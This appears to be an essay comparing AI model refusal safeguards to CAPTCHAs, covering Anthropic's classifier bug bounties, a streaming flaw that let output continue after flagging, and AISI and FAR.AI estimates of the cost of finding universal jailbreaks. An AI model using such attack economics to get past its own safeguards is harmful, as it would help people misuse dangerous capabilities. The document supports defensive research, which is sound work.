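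Researchers use different thresholds to classify jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's later classifiers, counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such defences work or to compare them. Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied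 that this was not a real jailbreak.

### What refusals share with CAPTCHAs

Anyone with an account can send a model a request and see at once whether it refuses, much as anyone can request a CAPTCHA and find out whether an answer passes. A request costs very little, so an attacker can try thousands. The company has to release its defence before it knows what people will try, and the attacker can then study that defence for as long as it stays in use. The company cannot simply refuse more requests, because that would block too many legitimate users, just as distorting text further would have made too many people fail CAPTCHAs.

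Research on adversarial examples, subtly altered pictures that can also mislead CAPTCHA solvers, shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence in advance. After researchers discovered in 2013 that such pictures could fool image classifiers, many others proposed defences and tested them against the attacks known at the time. Most published defences failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Training a classifier on adversarial examples worked better than most other defences, but it only reduced the errors and often made the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Anthropic takes the same approach when it uses generated attacks as training examples, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

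### Where the comparison breaks down

Refusals depend on the purpose of a request, which the text may not reveal, rather than on a gap between people and machines. Both can send harmful or harmless requests, and the model is usually able to answer either kind. Security professionals break into networks with the owner's permission, and Anthropic points out that only the context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation, separates this from a crime. If a consultant and a criminal send the same words, no classifier that sees only those words can tell them apart. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to block such requests until the company had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy. A personhood credential would not be enough, because it shows that the holder is one person but not what job they do.

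Progress in AI also helps companies that defend language models more than it helped the designers of CAPTCHAs. The people who solve CAPTCHAs hardly improve from year to year, but a company can build its classifiers from newer models and train them on every jailbreak it learns about. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and, before release, attacked it with its latest automated tools. However, more capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science test with how often they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

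A language model's user often has an account with a history, whereas a CAPTCHA is usually shown to a stranger. Someone who tries thousands of jailbreaks leaves thousands of suspicious requests on record, and the company can ban the account or respond more gradually. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, but this adds the price of those accounts to the cost of a jailbreak.

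A single successful attack on a language model's refusals can do far more damage than one on a CAPTCHA. A spammer who gets past a CAPTCHA may earn 0.2 cents from the account, and the website can close it the next day. If a model helps someone carry out a chemical attack, the harm can't be undone. A failure rate that would be excellent for a sign-up page may therefore be much too high for a model that can explain how to make weapons.

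A jailbreak is also reusable. A correct CAPTCHA answer admits one visitor once, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly and pass it on to others:

cost per use = cost of finding the jailbreak ÷ number of uses before the company fixes it

A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $140 per use if people use it 100 times, but $1,400 per use if the company fixes it after ten. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable way to report it. Better reporting would make attacks more expensive even if jailbreaks were no harder to find.

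### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on jailbreak attempts excluded from the training data. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. On real traffic to Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

Anthropic had also run a bug bounty on an earlier prototype. It invited 405 people, including experienced attackers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six in similar detail. One report seemed to succeed, but it relied on a flaw outside the classifier that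 would have been just as useful to a real attacker: the system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

The bounty tested the prototype, which refused many more harmless requests than the later version with the low refusal rate. The bounty result therefore doesn't show how the later version would have fared against the same people.

Cunningham and colleagues filled part of this gap a year later by testing several designs with human attackers. The original pair of classifiers checked requests and replies separately, but some replies look harmful only when read alongside the request. A new "exchange classifier" checked both together. This increased the compute needed to run the system by about 50%, so the researchers then added a first classifier that needed less compute and passed on only the exchanges that looked suspicious.

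If the first classifier uses a third as much compute per exchange as the better one, and a tenth of exchanges go on to the better one, the average compute per exchange is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43 times what the better classifier alone would use. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

The last design added a linear probe, which uses numbers that the protected model calculates anyway while it writes:

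estimated probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers from inside the model, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged the probe's outputs over several tokens so that one odd word would not make a whole reply look harmful.

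| Design | Requests sent by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Requests per high-risk jailbreak | Computing cost, exchange classifier = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | About 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | About 19 |
| The same with a linear probe | – | – | – | Under 2.5 |

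The jailbreak counts are small. If the first two designs had been equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still have occurred about a quarter of the time. The two designs also protected different Claude models. However, the time testers needed also favours the exchange classifier. Against the original design, they found four jailbreaks that got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. Against the exchange classifier, they found only one, which took 100 hours.

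All three rates are below the one success in 10,000 attempts that Microsoft's researchers wanted from a CAPTCHA in 2005. This comparison makes the classifiers look better than they are, because a success against them is a method that works repeatedly.

The last design had the best results. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The design flagged 500 of every million real requests (0.05%), compared with 3,800 (0.38%) for the 2025 system. Most of those 500 flags are probably still mistakes. If ten requests in a million were dangerous, at least 490 of the flags would be wrong. If the original design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the figure reported in 2025, the newest would add about 1%.

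A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions against the third design, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Testing by one group, however extensive, can't rule out the same outcome for the fourth design.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse, which would protect against attackers who need reliable information. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. Guessing would have scored about 25%. Cunningham and colleagues did not expect this protection to last, since other jailbreaks could do less harm to the model's abilities. A 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, summarised in PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks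 show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, supports them, finding that the best models lose little ability when jailbroken.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the defences of leading models by attacking them. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons on one system. A system released six months later required a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours. Yet by late 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

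Two systems are too few to show a trend, and these came from one of the best-defended fields. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave the same institute's figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can cheaply remove the refusal training, switch off any classifiers and ignore later fixes.

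In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the effort in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combines known kinds of jailbreak into new ones. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and estimated how much an attacker with this toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
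|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit for one kind of attack. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort of their own. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The models can still be compared, because all four faced the same attacks. The difference between them also weakens the protection that the best two provide, since an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to jailbreak and still capable enough to help. FAR.AI says every weakness it found is of a known type with a known defence, which suggests that the developers of the weaker models could have removed most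 of the difference if they had spent the money.

Later results show further gains and some losses. On OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, which tests refusal training, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol was nevertheless one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, so its classifiers probably blocked many of them. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely without refusing more harmless ones.

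During development of the next model, GPT-6.2, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall and changed the model's refusal behaviour before release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judged that this only partly solved the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, describes a particularly large drop in refusals. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused a dangerous biology task 2.1% of the time, although earlier models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected, but only by one layer. The task measured whether the model refused a plainly dangerous request, which is easier than resisting a jailbreak.

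Anthropic's results are also mixed. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Developers have to train each new model to refuse harmful requests, and the training sometimes works less well than it did for the previous model.

### Whether AI tools will lower the price

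Seven hours of expert time is a substantial obstacle for attackers who work by hand, because few people have the skill and those who do can usually find better-paid work. But in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs computing time and access to the model more than skill, and computing tends to get cheaper. Expert hours are therefore the measure of robustness that AI tools are most likely to make obsolete, just as free image models undercut the 2010 argument that CAPTCHA solvers cost too much to develop.

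Suppose the cost of an automated search halved every six months. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find today would cost $3,500 in a year if the defence stayed the same. To keep the cost at $14,000, the company would have to make its defence four times as hard to beat every year.

The company has several advantages over attackers. It can run the same tools before release without risking a ban, and it can look inside its own model, while most attackers see only the replies. Automated attacks also tend to need a great many requests, which makes them easier to notice. Defence also takes less computing than it used to. Anthropic cut the computing for its classifiers more than 40-fold between the first exchange classifier and the final design, so it could add further checks. Websites never had this advantage with CAPTCHAs, because making the test harder always took more time from honest visitors.

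Some specialists have become more hopeful as a result. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on robustness for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about stopping determined people from misusing AI. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, which is encouraging because companies can choose to make that effort, but the gains can therefore disappear when a company is in a hurry.

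The evidence so far suggests that a few companies have made real progress, but it cannot show whether that progress will last, because most comparisons hold the attack roughly constant and change the model. A better test would run each year's best attack tools against each year's defences and track whether universal jailbreaks become harder or easier to find. FAR.AI plans to keep its leaderboard up to date, which could provide this test if its toolkit improves as fast as real attackers' tools do.

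Even an unbreakable defence on closed models would keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until open models had it too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare for an ability before everyone has it. To prepare for cyberattacks, for example, they could use closed models to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers get an open model that can find them. There is early evidence that developers can prevent an open model from learning some harmful skills by leaving certain data out of its training, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.
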